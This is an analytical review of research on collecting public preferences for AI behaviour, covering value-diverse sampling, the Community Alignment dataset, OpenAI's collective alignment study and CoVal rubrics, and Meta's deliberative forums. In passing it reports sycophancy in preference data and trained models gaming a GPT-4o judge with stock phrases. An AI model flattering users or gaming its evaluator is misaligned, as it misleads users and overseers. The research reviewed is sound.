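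The spread of scores is weak evidence of stable differences between individuals, though people didn't necessarily pick at random. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people can form views on the spot. A better test would be whether someone's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

The models' scores are less spread out partly because each is an average over all the prompts on a dimension. They may also be too extreme, because the judge recorded a tie only when its two readings, one for each order of the answers, conflicted with exactly equal confidence. So an answer barely more secular than the balanced one would usually score 1, while a person who always picked the balanced answer would score 0.5. This raises the models' minimum scores and so lowers the share of people who reach them.

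GPT-4o's mistakes as the judge are probably a smaller problem. On the survey's hand-labelled answers, it correctly distinguished traditional from secular-rational values 80–84% of the time, and survival from self-expression values 88–91% of the time, depending on the language. But those answers were chosen to be distinct, so it may have done worse on the models' ordinary replies. Random mistakes can't explain the lean, because they would make the models look closer to the middle, but a consistent bias in GPT-4o could explain it.

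The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement. When asked in Hindi, it emphasised free access, accuracy and saving time. Collecting answers in several languages might therefore add some variety without special instructions.

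### How alike models' answers are

Researchers can test the second claim about models more directly by looking at sets of candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers to each survey prompt independently, at a temperature of one, which makes word choice fairly random. Only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Changing the temperature did not reliably raise these shares, because different words can express the same values.

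If a model gave a traditional answer 4% of the time on every prompt, about 15% of sets of four independent answers would include at least one (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). Raising this to 60% would take more than 20 answers per prompt, far more than a rater could compare. But the rate must vary between prompts and models, so for some prompts even 20 would not be enough.

Jiang and colleagues argued more broadly in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models produce the same ideas. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, which reportedly fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues ran a similar test on 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Of the 750 responses, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver, and the rest used many rarer comparisons.

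Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would have little in common anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but it is hard to say how large the problem is without comparable answers written by people.

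Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by scoring the values in an answer rather than its general resemblance to others. But they also did not compare the models' answers with answers that people wrote to the same prompts. Their survey shows what people picked from a set of answers that the researchers had deliberately varied. People asked to write productivity tips might also produce few traditional replies. Even then, there would be reason to vary the answers when collecting preference data, because raters can want something that few writers would offer unprompted.

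### Asking for answers that differ

When a model writes four answers independently, they may all be nearly the same. The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes an answer less likely to enter the set if a similar one is already there. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write the whole set at once instead of using the elaborate statistical methods that exist for this. Their prompt began, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", and the rest only told the model how to separate the responses.

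GPT-4o replied to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, and each reply began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, another proposed talking through the unfinished task, a third suggested working for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. The second set offers a real choice, even if its replies are hard to place on either Inglehart-Welzel dimension.

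Across the survey prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. Many sets still lacked one or the other. The gains came without the prompt mentioning either dimension.

The models evidently could write such answers but rarely did so by default. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of models' answers. It is harder to establish whether the added variety matters. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tried negatively correlated sampling on school maths problems and comments on pupils' essays, asking for 20 responses with "diverse instructional values". They compared the results with work by human teachers and curriculum writers.

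In that study, prompting for diversity mostly led the models to reword the kinds of task they already favoured, such as calculations and mechanical corrections, without widening the range of tasks. This is a reason for caution with preference data, though both findings can be true. A reference to family or faith may be enough to change the values a reply expresses, while inventing a different kind of maths problem takes more than new wording.

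Asking a model for a particular stance does not guarantee an answer that takes it, either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study based on Malaysian online discussions, sought three answers to each prompt, one agreeing, one disagreeing and one balanced, but the models did not always produce them. Researchers who use such methods need to check that each answer takes the intended position before treating a rater's choice as a vote for it.

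### What models learned from the different sets

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether more varied answers make it easier to train a model towards a given set of values. They took 6,071 opening prompts from PRISM, kept 608 for testing and prepared three versions of the candidate answers. Two versions came from the same Llama model, one with independent answers and the other with negatively correlated answers. The third had the original PRISM answers from 21 models, which are not the same 21 as in the survey. The survey included more recent models.

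GPT-4o, not a human, judged these answers, acting as a rater with a fixed preference, such as always wanting the most traditional answer. The researchers used its choices to steer or train two Llama models by four methods. Prompt steering shows the model ten prompts with the preferred answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. The other two methods train the fine-tuned model further, with either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and training favours those that score above the group's average.

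The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the larger model's new answers as more traditional, or more survival-oriented, than the original model's. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Preference and method | One model, independent answers | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Traditional: fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
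| Traditional: DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Traditional: GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival: prompt steering | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Survival: fine-tuning | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Survival: DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival: GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

The differences are large and mostly consistent. One model writing deliberately varied answers was more useful than 21 models writing independently, because similar answers added noise to the training data. When the judge could not tell several answers apart, the researchers had to pick the "preferred" one arbitrarily.

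The paper goes too far in saying that the new sampling helps for every method and value. When the researchers steered the smaller model towards survival values by prompting, it scored 42.8% with the varied answers and 49.4% with the original PRISM ones. Gains for secular-rational values were modest in the larger model, which reached 55% with fine-tuning or GRPO and 64% with DPO. Independent answers also worked in some cases. With them, DPO moved the smaller model towards self-expression in 67.6% of comparisons. The results are better evidence that ordinary answers make training inefficient than that they make it impossible. Even rare traditional answers could provide a usable signal if there were far more prompts.

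GPT-4o both chose the training answers and marked the results, which is reasonable for comparing the three versions. But a model could score well by learning whatever GPT-4o detects most easily. After training or steering on varied answers, some replies about organic food began with phrases such as "From a scientific perspective", and one model described itself as a critical thinker. Such phrases could raise a score without making the advice more useful. When the researchers later collected Community Alignment, they told the model to leave out openings like these.

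### The Community Alignment dataset

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. In each comparison, a rater chose one of four answers, which can yield three pairs for training a reward model. The raters were separate from the participants in the 15,000-person YouGov survey, so the survey's results do not describe them.

A data-labelling company hired the raters in two waves, in April and May 2025 and in September and October 2025. It paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Raters began with prompts from a list of 1,146, which a Llama model had written and professionals had translated. They then wrote their own prompts about something important to them. Conversations lasted two to four turns, and the raters wrote every prompt after the first turn themselves. Each opening set had three negatively correlated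 answers and a default one, and each later set had four negatively correlated answers.

The prepared prompts make up for a weakness of PRISM, where few people asked the same thing. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions on them differ. But the instructions for writing the prompts excluded politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. The overlap in what people judged is therefore greatest on topics such as travel, writing and planning, where differences in values may matter least.

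The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives researchers more data on each person's tastes. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing. Some training tasks had only one relevant answer. For example, when the request was for a science essay, the other answers were about things like a recipe or a Mediterranean cruise. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed these or other quality checks.

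The company tried to match its raters to each country's generative AI users, rather than to the whole population, on age, gender and education. For ethnicity, it used census figures or similar sources. Even this was difficult. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Everyone needed some English, because the instructions and written explanations were in English even when the conversations were not.

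To reduce the imbalances, the researchers recruited more people from underrepresented groups in the second wave and selected subsets that come closer to their targets on age, gender and ethnicity:

| Country | All raters | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 775 |
| Brazil | 703 | 575 |
| United States | 672 | 350 |
| Italy | 531 | 290 |
| France | 505 | 225 |

Most groups in the subsets are within five percentage points of the target, but the over-55s in France and Italy are further off. The selection did not balance education or politics. In the Indian subset, 74% had a post-secondary degree or had gone on to graduate study. In the American subset, 34% described themselves as left-leaning and 15% as right-leaning, a serious imbalance for a dataset meant to capture differences in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes Community Alignment in its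 abstract as the most representative dataset of its kind, but its appendix cautions against treating even the balanced subsets as fully representative.

A choice among four answers also doesn't show whether the rater would have found another one acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* illustrates this with 107 prompts that three people each judged. The answer labelled A won on 57 prompts and B on 36, but B came first when the researchers counted how many people found each answer acceptable. Some of the disagreement in Community Alignment may likewise be between people who would have accepted the same answer.

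### Early uses of the data

No direct replication of the five-country survey appears to have been published by October 2026, but researchers have begun to use its dataset, Community Alignment. *MixDPO* (2026) uses only the English part to test a training method designed for raters with varied preferences. This excludes two-thirds of the comparisons, including most of what distinguishes the dataset from earlier ones.

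*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether human raters encourage sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users when they shouldn't, by preferring answers that agree with the user. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in data from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which some of the team also worked on.

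The difference was larger when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grading model labelled as wrong. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what they are asked to judge.

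The candidate answers may also be part of the explanation. The two answers in a pair were equally agreeable 70% of the time in Community Alignment, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 40% in Anthropic's data. Community Alignment's model had been told to vary the values in its answers, which need not change whether they agree with the user. Raters can't show a preference for agreement when the answers agree equally. Without these ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both older datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, so the lack of variety accounts for some of the gap between the datasets, but not all of it.

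## From public preferences to written rules at OpenAI

A rater's choice among four answers, even varied ones, does not specify how a model should respond to the next prompt. OpenAI has spent several years trying to turn such choices into written guidance for its models. This requires finding a criterion that explains a preference, then turning that criterion into a general rule.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a manager who believes women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Ranking one reply above another expresses a preference. A criterion such as "Warn the user about the legal risks" explains the ranking but applies only to this prompt. Many general rules would fit that criterion. One might require a warning whenever a question touches on the law, though OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) takes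 a different approach to a user who types "legal insider trading". The model should simply explain what is legal, and a reply condemning insider trading counts as a violation. Another rule might require warnings only when the user has revealed a plan to harm someone. Raters who agree about the manager could disagree about these rules, and the only way to find out is to ask them about other cases or about the rules themselves.

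### Early grants and pilots

In May 2023, OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and gave ten teams $100,000 each, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One team built a chatbot that discussed scenarios with people and summarised what mattered to them on "value cards". Another gave people voting tokens to spread across statements, which showed both what they supported and how strongly.

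Most teams struggled to recruit people with poor internet access. Some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behaved. If that is generally true, online surveys will overstate public approval. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, ran focus groups online and in person, but speech recognition software performed poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, which makes it hard to base a lasting rule on them.

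OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems. By February 2025, the company had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. It conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, though they had led to some changes in the Spec.

### The August 2025 study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. The rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the United Kingdom, India, Kenya and Japan. As in PRISM, participants had to be able to read English, but here they could write their explanations in their native language.

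Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts rather than the Spec itself. OpenAI had selected these prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal reply. They covered parts of the Spec on fairness, uncertainty, empathy, political persuasion and erotica, among others. In the copy of the post kept by Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, one sample prompt was a request for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini, with explicit language allowed. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking. They also rated ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own.

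To vary the candidate answers, the researchers had a model imagine different opinions about the best reply and write answers to match. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, three answers came from this procedure and GPT-4o wrote the fourth, while Hitzig and colleagues describe four answers drawn at random from the varied set. Either way, participants probably had a wider choice than raters who compare several ordinary replies, although a model had imagined the opinions behind the answers.

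### What the 80% agreement measures

OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker to compare people's rankings with the Spec. The ranker is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before answering. It receives the Spec and ranks the same four answers according to it. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

OpenAI does not specify how it counted agreement, but the usual method compares rankings pair by pair. Four answers make six pairs. If the ranker puts them in the order A, B, C, D and a participant prefers A, C, B, D, the two agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. A random order would agree on three pairs on average.

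The figure therefore measures how often people ranked a particular set of answers the same way as one model did, based on its reading of the Spec. It doesn't measure approval of the Spec, since participants did not vote on any of its rules. Like the choices in Community Alignment, the rankings also don't show which answers someone would accept. A person might rank the explicit Santorini story last and still think adults should be able to ask for one.

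It is also unclear how much the Spec contributed to the agreement. People and GPT-5 Thinking presumably both dislike false, rude or evasive answers, and would often agree about them whatever the Spec contained. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec, but it reports no such comparison. It warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec. It also gives an example of a sentence that can produce different rankings depending on how it is read. Under that sentence, models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

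*SpecEval* (2025), a study from outside OpenAI, tests whether models' answers follow their developers' published rules, mainly by having a model judge its own answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on rules such as avoiding political manipulation. Unlike the ranker's figure, which measures whether people's preferences match the Spec, this score measures whether a model obeys it. The lower score on political manipulation could mean that GPT-4.1 broke the rule more often or that the judging model applied it more strictly.

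Agreement with the ranker varied by subject. OpenAI calculated it for each part of the Spec using only conversations that GPT-5 Thinking had rated as highly relevant to that part. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. Low agreement was concentrated in what OpenAI calls speech boundaries: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

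### Turning disagreements into proposals

The researchers focused on the largest gaps between participants and the ranker, and tried two ways of writing new rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model analyzed the rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the Spec, tested them with the ranker, and kept those that increased agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the material and proposed changes, and a reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address them.

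The researcher noticed, and the automated method missed, that participants would value a model that recognised indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, a person cannot read everything if the number of participants grows much larger. The automated method can, but a proposal may succeed under it only because of how GPT-5 Thinking happens to interpret the wording. OpenAI acknowledges that neither method can establish what people think of a rule from their comments on single conversations, and that finding out would require going back to ask them.

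### The changes OpenAI accepted and refused

Two published summaries of the study report the same main decisions. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both list the same adopted change and the same two rejected proposals. The first also gives the old and new wording of the adopted change. The table compares these decisions with the Spec of 27 October 2025.

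| Proposal | Decision in August 2025 | Spec of 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is acceptable whatever its subject | Adopted | Contains the new wording |
| Allow more political content tailored to individuals or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale targeting | Ban remains |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for research and product work | Ban remains, with exceptions for contexts such as science and art |

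The adopted change was modest. The old text already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, regardless of the politician, party or campaign it concerns. The change looks like what OpenAI calls a clarification, where participants want something the Spec's principles already support, rather than a change of principle. The two proposals OpenAI did not adopt would have lifted prohibitions.

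That pattern follows partly from how OpenAI ranks its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can override defaults such as tone, but not rules at the "root" or "system" level. The ban on targeted political manipulation is a root rule, and the ban on erotica is a system rule. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules higher in this hierarchy. The areas where participants disagreed most with the Spec therefore include some of the rules they were least able to change.

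An example in the October Spec illustrates a good argument for refusing the proposal on political tailoring. A 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. A rater could easily prefer an answer that appeals to his concerns as a parent, since he asked to be persuaded. But anyone who wanted to manipulate such a man could pretend to be him and send the same message. Under the Spec, the model therefore gives neutral information on his interests and general arguments for the other candidate. A rater could prefer the tailored answer in this conversation and still oppose a rule that would allow tailoring in every conversation.

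The case for deferring erotica was more practical, and OpenAI's position changed quickly. In mid-October, about seven weeks after OpenAI published the study, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that the company had said it would allow erotic content through ChatGPT. The Spec released later that month still restricted it, with a comment that OpenAI was exploring how to allow it in age-appropriate contexts. In the same comment, OpenAI traces the idea to requests from users and developers after the first Spec appeared in May 2024. Because many users already wanted what the study's participants wanted, it is hard to credit the study with the shift.

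Two other passages in the October Spec concern subjects from the study. One is an instruction to treat indirect expressions of suicidal intent as seriously as explicit ones when the context suggests a real risk. The other is an example in which the model should agree to write a paragraph criticising "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. The Spec does not link either passage to the participants' views.

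### From rankings to criteria

CoVal uses the criteria from the same study. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that an answer should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. They could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these.

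Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove entries such as "+1" and "I like this", along with entries that contradicted themselves, such as a request to be neutral and take one side. That left 986 prompts and around 15,000 individual criteria, called rubric items, an average of 15.4 per prompt. They released two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the items, including those that conflict with one another. CoVal-core has at most four per prompt. To produce it, the researchers used language models to help merge similar items and select highly rated ones that were compatible with one another.

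The smaller version is easier to use, but it resolves disagreements that the larger one preserves. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one item in CoVal-full, the model should stick to economics and avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Under others, it should give relevant Islamic context and assess how polygyny affects gender equality. Of these, CoVal-core keeps only the point about gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

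To score an answer with CoVal-full, they add up a contribution from every item that the answer satisfies and divide by the highest achievable total:

score = Σ (mean rating × fourth root of number of raters) / highest achievable total

The sum covers only the satisfied items. Suppose four items for the manager's prompt received the ratings below. The items paraphrase real ones, but the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

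| Item | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution if satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks | +8 | 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| State a clear moral objection | +5 | 16 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Give examples of successful women leaders | +9 | 1 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Help the manager as long as the advice is legal | −6 | 16 | −6 × 2 = −12 |

The best possible answer satisfies the first three items but not the last, for a total of 35. An answer that warns the manager and objects on moral grounds scores 26/35, or 0.74. If it also explains lawful ways to avoid hiring women, its score drops to 14/35, or 0.40.

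The example also shows a weakness in the rule. Sixteen people with a mean rating of +5 add 10 points, while one person who wrote an item and rated it +9 adds 9. People are likely to rate their own suggestions highly, because they are unlikely to write down something they don't care about. If all six ready-made items survived the cleaning, about nine of the 15 items on an average prompt had only one rater.

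Averaging causes a different problem, which is more serious for comparing cultures. If half of the raters give an item +10 and the other half give it −10, its mean is zero, so the most divisive item possible has no effect on the score, even if the raters split exactly by country. CoVal-full at least keeps such items in the released data, so other researchers can find them and combine the ratings differently.

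CoVal-core has a simpler score, the share of its items that an answer satisfies. GPT-5 models scored well above 50% with both versions. The models that reason before answering did better than their chat counterparts, and an internal model that complied more often with harmful requests did worst.

It can be difficult to decide whether an answer satisfies an item. In one example, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core item requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate, morally and socially, as heterosexual ones. GPT-5's chat version received credit for this, but on a plain reading its answer only advises kindness and notes that families believe different things. The item also fits poorly with another in the same rubric, which requires a neutral tone free of personal opinions.

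### Whether the criteria predict preferences

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people, using 140 of the prompts. Of these people, 685 were returning participants, who saw only prompts they had judged before, and 297 were new participants from 31 countries. Participants ranked three answers to each prompt: the crowd's favourite from the original study, a version that a model had rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and one that a model had rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

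When two answers had different scores, the person judging them preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's overall order better, matching it on 75% of pairs with CoVal-full and 76% with CoVal-core. Guessing would give 50% on either measure.

The scores can match the crowd more often than they match individuals because people disagree. Suppose 70% of raters favour the more popular answer in every pair. A score that always picked the more popular answer would match the crowd every time but individuals only 70% of the time. A score that picked it in three-quarters of pairs would match individuals 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). So the low figure for individuals reflects differences between raters as well as faults in the rubrics, and the scores may not capture what most individuals want even though they often match the crowd.

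The scores had lower concordance on the original answers, at 0.61 for CoVal-full and 0.58 for CoVal-core, even though participants had written the criteria while looking at those answers. Hitzig and colleagues describe this as matching about four of six pairs, but the figures work out to 3.7 and 3.5, compared with three expected by chance.

Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests because the original answers had a wider range of scores. But they also found that wider gaps in score made preferences easier to predict, which makes the result more puzzling. One possible explanation is that two of the three later answers were rewrites meant to improve on the third. People might have preferred a rewrite because it was better in general rather than because it satisfied the criteria. Comparing the two rewrites could test this, since one ignored the criteria, but the researchers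 give no separate figure for how often people preferred the one based on the criteria.

The weak result on the original answers also raises the question of whether the Model Spec Ranker owed much of its success to a general sense of which answers people like. Participants' own criteria recovered the crowd's order on about 60% of pairs, while GPT-5 Thinking with the Spec agreed with people about 80% of the time. The two measures may not be comparable, but such a general sense could explain the gap.

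### Consultation without a vote

OpenAI opened its account of the 2025 study with the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and named increased legitimacy as a key goal. The process gave the public a narrower role than that principle suggests. OpenAI chose the prompts, a model wrote the answers, and participants never saw the proposed rules based on their judgements. OpenAI then decided internally which to adopt. In its 2026 account of how it writes the Spec, OpenAI explains that any employee can comment or propose changes and that a broad group from across the company approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several influences on that group, along with safety policy and new products.

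OpenAI answers many of these criticisms and acknowledges many of the limitations itself. It argues that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing erotica against children's safety or a persuasive letter against the danger of mass manipulation. Reviewers also had to consider things the data could not show, such as whether a model can reliably infer what a user intends. The company calls the study an early experiment, accepts that heavy automation may weaken its legitimacy, and says consequential changes need more deliberation and expert advice. For disagreements that no single default can resolve, it suggests personalisation and perhaps, in future, several defaults reflecting different values.

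The point about wider risks is persuasive, but it is also a reason to explain those risks to participants and ask again. OpenAI brought back 685 of them to rank new answers for CoVal. A follow-up could also have shown them the proposed rules, with the company's objections, and recorded whether they changed their minds. Without it, there is no way to tell whether the people who favoured tailored political content would still want it after hearing about the father and the impostor.

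OpenAI deserves credit for releasing its data and for publishing the changes it refused to make alongside those it made. Outsiders can see where the company overruled participants' preferences, which is rarely possible when developers train models on private ratings. This makes the study a useful public consultation, but it does not mean that the public consented to the resulting rules.

Neither of OpenAI's two posts on this material reports results by country, either for agreement with the Spec or for the ratings of criteria, so the 80% average could hide much lower agreement in a particular country. Americans, who made up a third of the sample, had a large influence on that average.

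Such results are hard to extract from CoVal because only about 17 people judged each prompt. If a third of them lived in the United States, that leaves around 11 people for the other 18 countries, or fewer than one per country. A researcher who knew where each participant lived could combine many prompts to compare, for example, how often people in Kenya and Japan wanted the model to stay neutral. But participants saw different selections of prompts, so the comparison would have to separate differences in opinion from differences in the prompts each group judged.

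## Preferences after discussion: forums and repeated global polls

OpenAI's participants judged answers on first sight, and the company did not later ask whether its objections had changed their minds. Other organisations survey people before and after a discussion. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a weekend of online discussions about chatbots. Beforehand, 34% of the American participants wanted a chatbot to tell users that it was a bot every time it replied. Afterwards 19% did, and more preferred a reminder every few questions or a single notice at registration.

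The first figure measures quick reactions, and the second measures judgements people reached after hearing arguments and discussing them. Both are real opinions, but they have different uses. A developer who wants to know whether reminders will annoy users next week should probably look at quick reactions, because those users won't have spent a weekend discussing the question. There is more reason to use considered judgements for a lasting rule, such as one on what a chatbot may remember about people. Neither survey produced preference data, since participants rated proposals instead of choosing between answers.

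### How a deliberative poll works

The weekend was a deliberative poll, a survey that people take before and after receiving balanced information and discussing it in groups. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A polling company surveys a sample of the public and asks who would like to take part. Those who attend get briefing materials, checked by an outside advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. They then meet by video in small groups of eight to ten people, according to Meta. Software manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have not spoken and intervenes when someone is uncivil. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in a session for everyone. At the end, participants take the survey again.

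People can also change their answers between two surveys without discussing anything, because of the news or because they had no firm view to begin with. The 2023 forum therefore had a control group, which took both surveys but did not attend the event or see the briefing materials. Subtracting the control group's change gives the shift that Chang and colleagues attribute to the forum:

net shift = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

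One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. American participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15, on a scale from 0 for strong opposition to 10 for strong support. The control group's rating also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77, so more than a third of the participants' drop would probably have happened without the forum. The net shift is about −0.6.

### The 2023 forum in four countries

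Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. YouGov surveyed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels there, and a third of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. Of those invited, 1,545 (39%) took part, between 336 and 414 in each country. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education.

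The agenda had 38 proposals. The table shows what percentage of participants supported some of them after the discussions.

| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| use data such as the user's online activity to personalise replies | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 |
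| be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73 | 66 | 66 | 67 |
| limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| draw perspectives from the user's national organisations, whatever their human rights record | 44 | 30 | 34 | 39 |
| draw perspectives from those organisations unless they conflict with human rights | 61 | 70 | 68 | 62 |

Participants in the four countries broadly agreed about consent and romance but disagreed about online activity, where Brazilian support was 37 points above German support before the discussions and 33 points above it afterwards. Each country's participants met separately in their own language, so there was little reason for the gap to close. Disagreement also persisted within countries. About 60% of German men but only 35% of German women thought chatbots should be able to give offensive replies in certain cases, and discussion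 barely narrowed that gap.

Some answers depended heavily on wording, even after a weekend of debate. In Brazil, 64% supported letting users interact with chatbots in any way they desired within the law, whether or not they were informed, but only 38% supported letting informed users interact however they liked "including romantic relationships". The first proposal doesn't mention romance, though it appears to permit nearly everything in the second.

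Another proposal was ambiguous. Chang and colleagues report that 77% of Brazilians and 48% of Spaniards wanted chatbots to draw perspectives from the country where the chatbots were created. Elsewhere in their report, the proposal is for chatbots to explain the trade-offs on a topic "from the country in which they were created". If participants saw that version, some may have thought "they" meant the trade-offs, and so been asking for local perspectives rather than those of the chatbot's home country.

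The next table gives the largest net shift in each country.

| Country | Proposal | Participants' change | Control group's change | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
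| United States | Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Chang and colleagues calculated net shifts for 36 proposals in four countries, or 144 in total. Thirty were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected if the forum had no effect. The clearest pattern was on personal data, where support in every country fell for using people's conversations without telling them and rose for letting people see and delete their conversations. Both shifts were significant everywhere except Germany.

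On other subjects, discussion shifted opinion in opposite directions in different countries. Support for secretly using a chatbot's help in a relationship with another person fell in Brazil (a net shift of −0.73) and rose in Germany (+0.45). Support for following international organisations when they conflict with local views fell in Brazil and rose in Spain. This counts against the idea that people everywhere would reach the same conclusions if they had the same information.

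The German results are the hardest to interpret. More than half of the largest net shift came from the control group, whose support for national sources fell for no obvious reason. Participants and the control group also differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Chang and colleagues say that the differences were small and that both groups were on the same side of each question. But the biggest gap, on romantic relationships, was 1.1 points, slightly more than the biggest German net shift. On that proposal, participants moved from 3.77 to 4.31, while the control group stayed at about 4.8. Discussion may have persuaded the participants, or their first answers may have been unusually low by chance and then moved back towards the average.

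These problems probably arise from who took part. Only 39% of the people invited to the event attended, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, which took much less effort. Even if the organisers assigned people to the two groups at random, those who remained in each group could differ in ways that weighting by age, gender and education would not correct.

### Two later forums on AI agents

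Broxmeyer (2024) announced the 2023 results in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* and promised a similar forum in more countries. Meta and Stanford held it in October 2024 with 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 more in a control group. The subject changed from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

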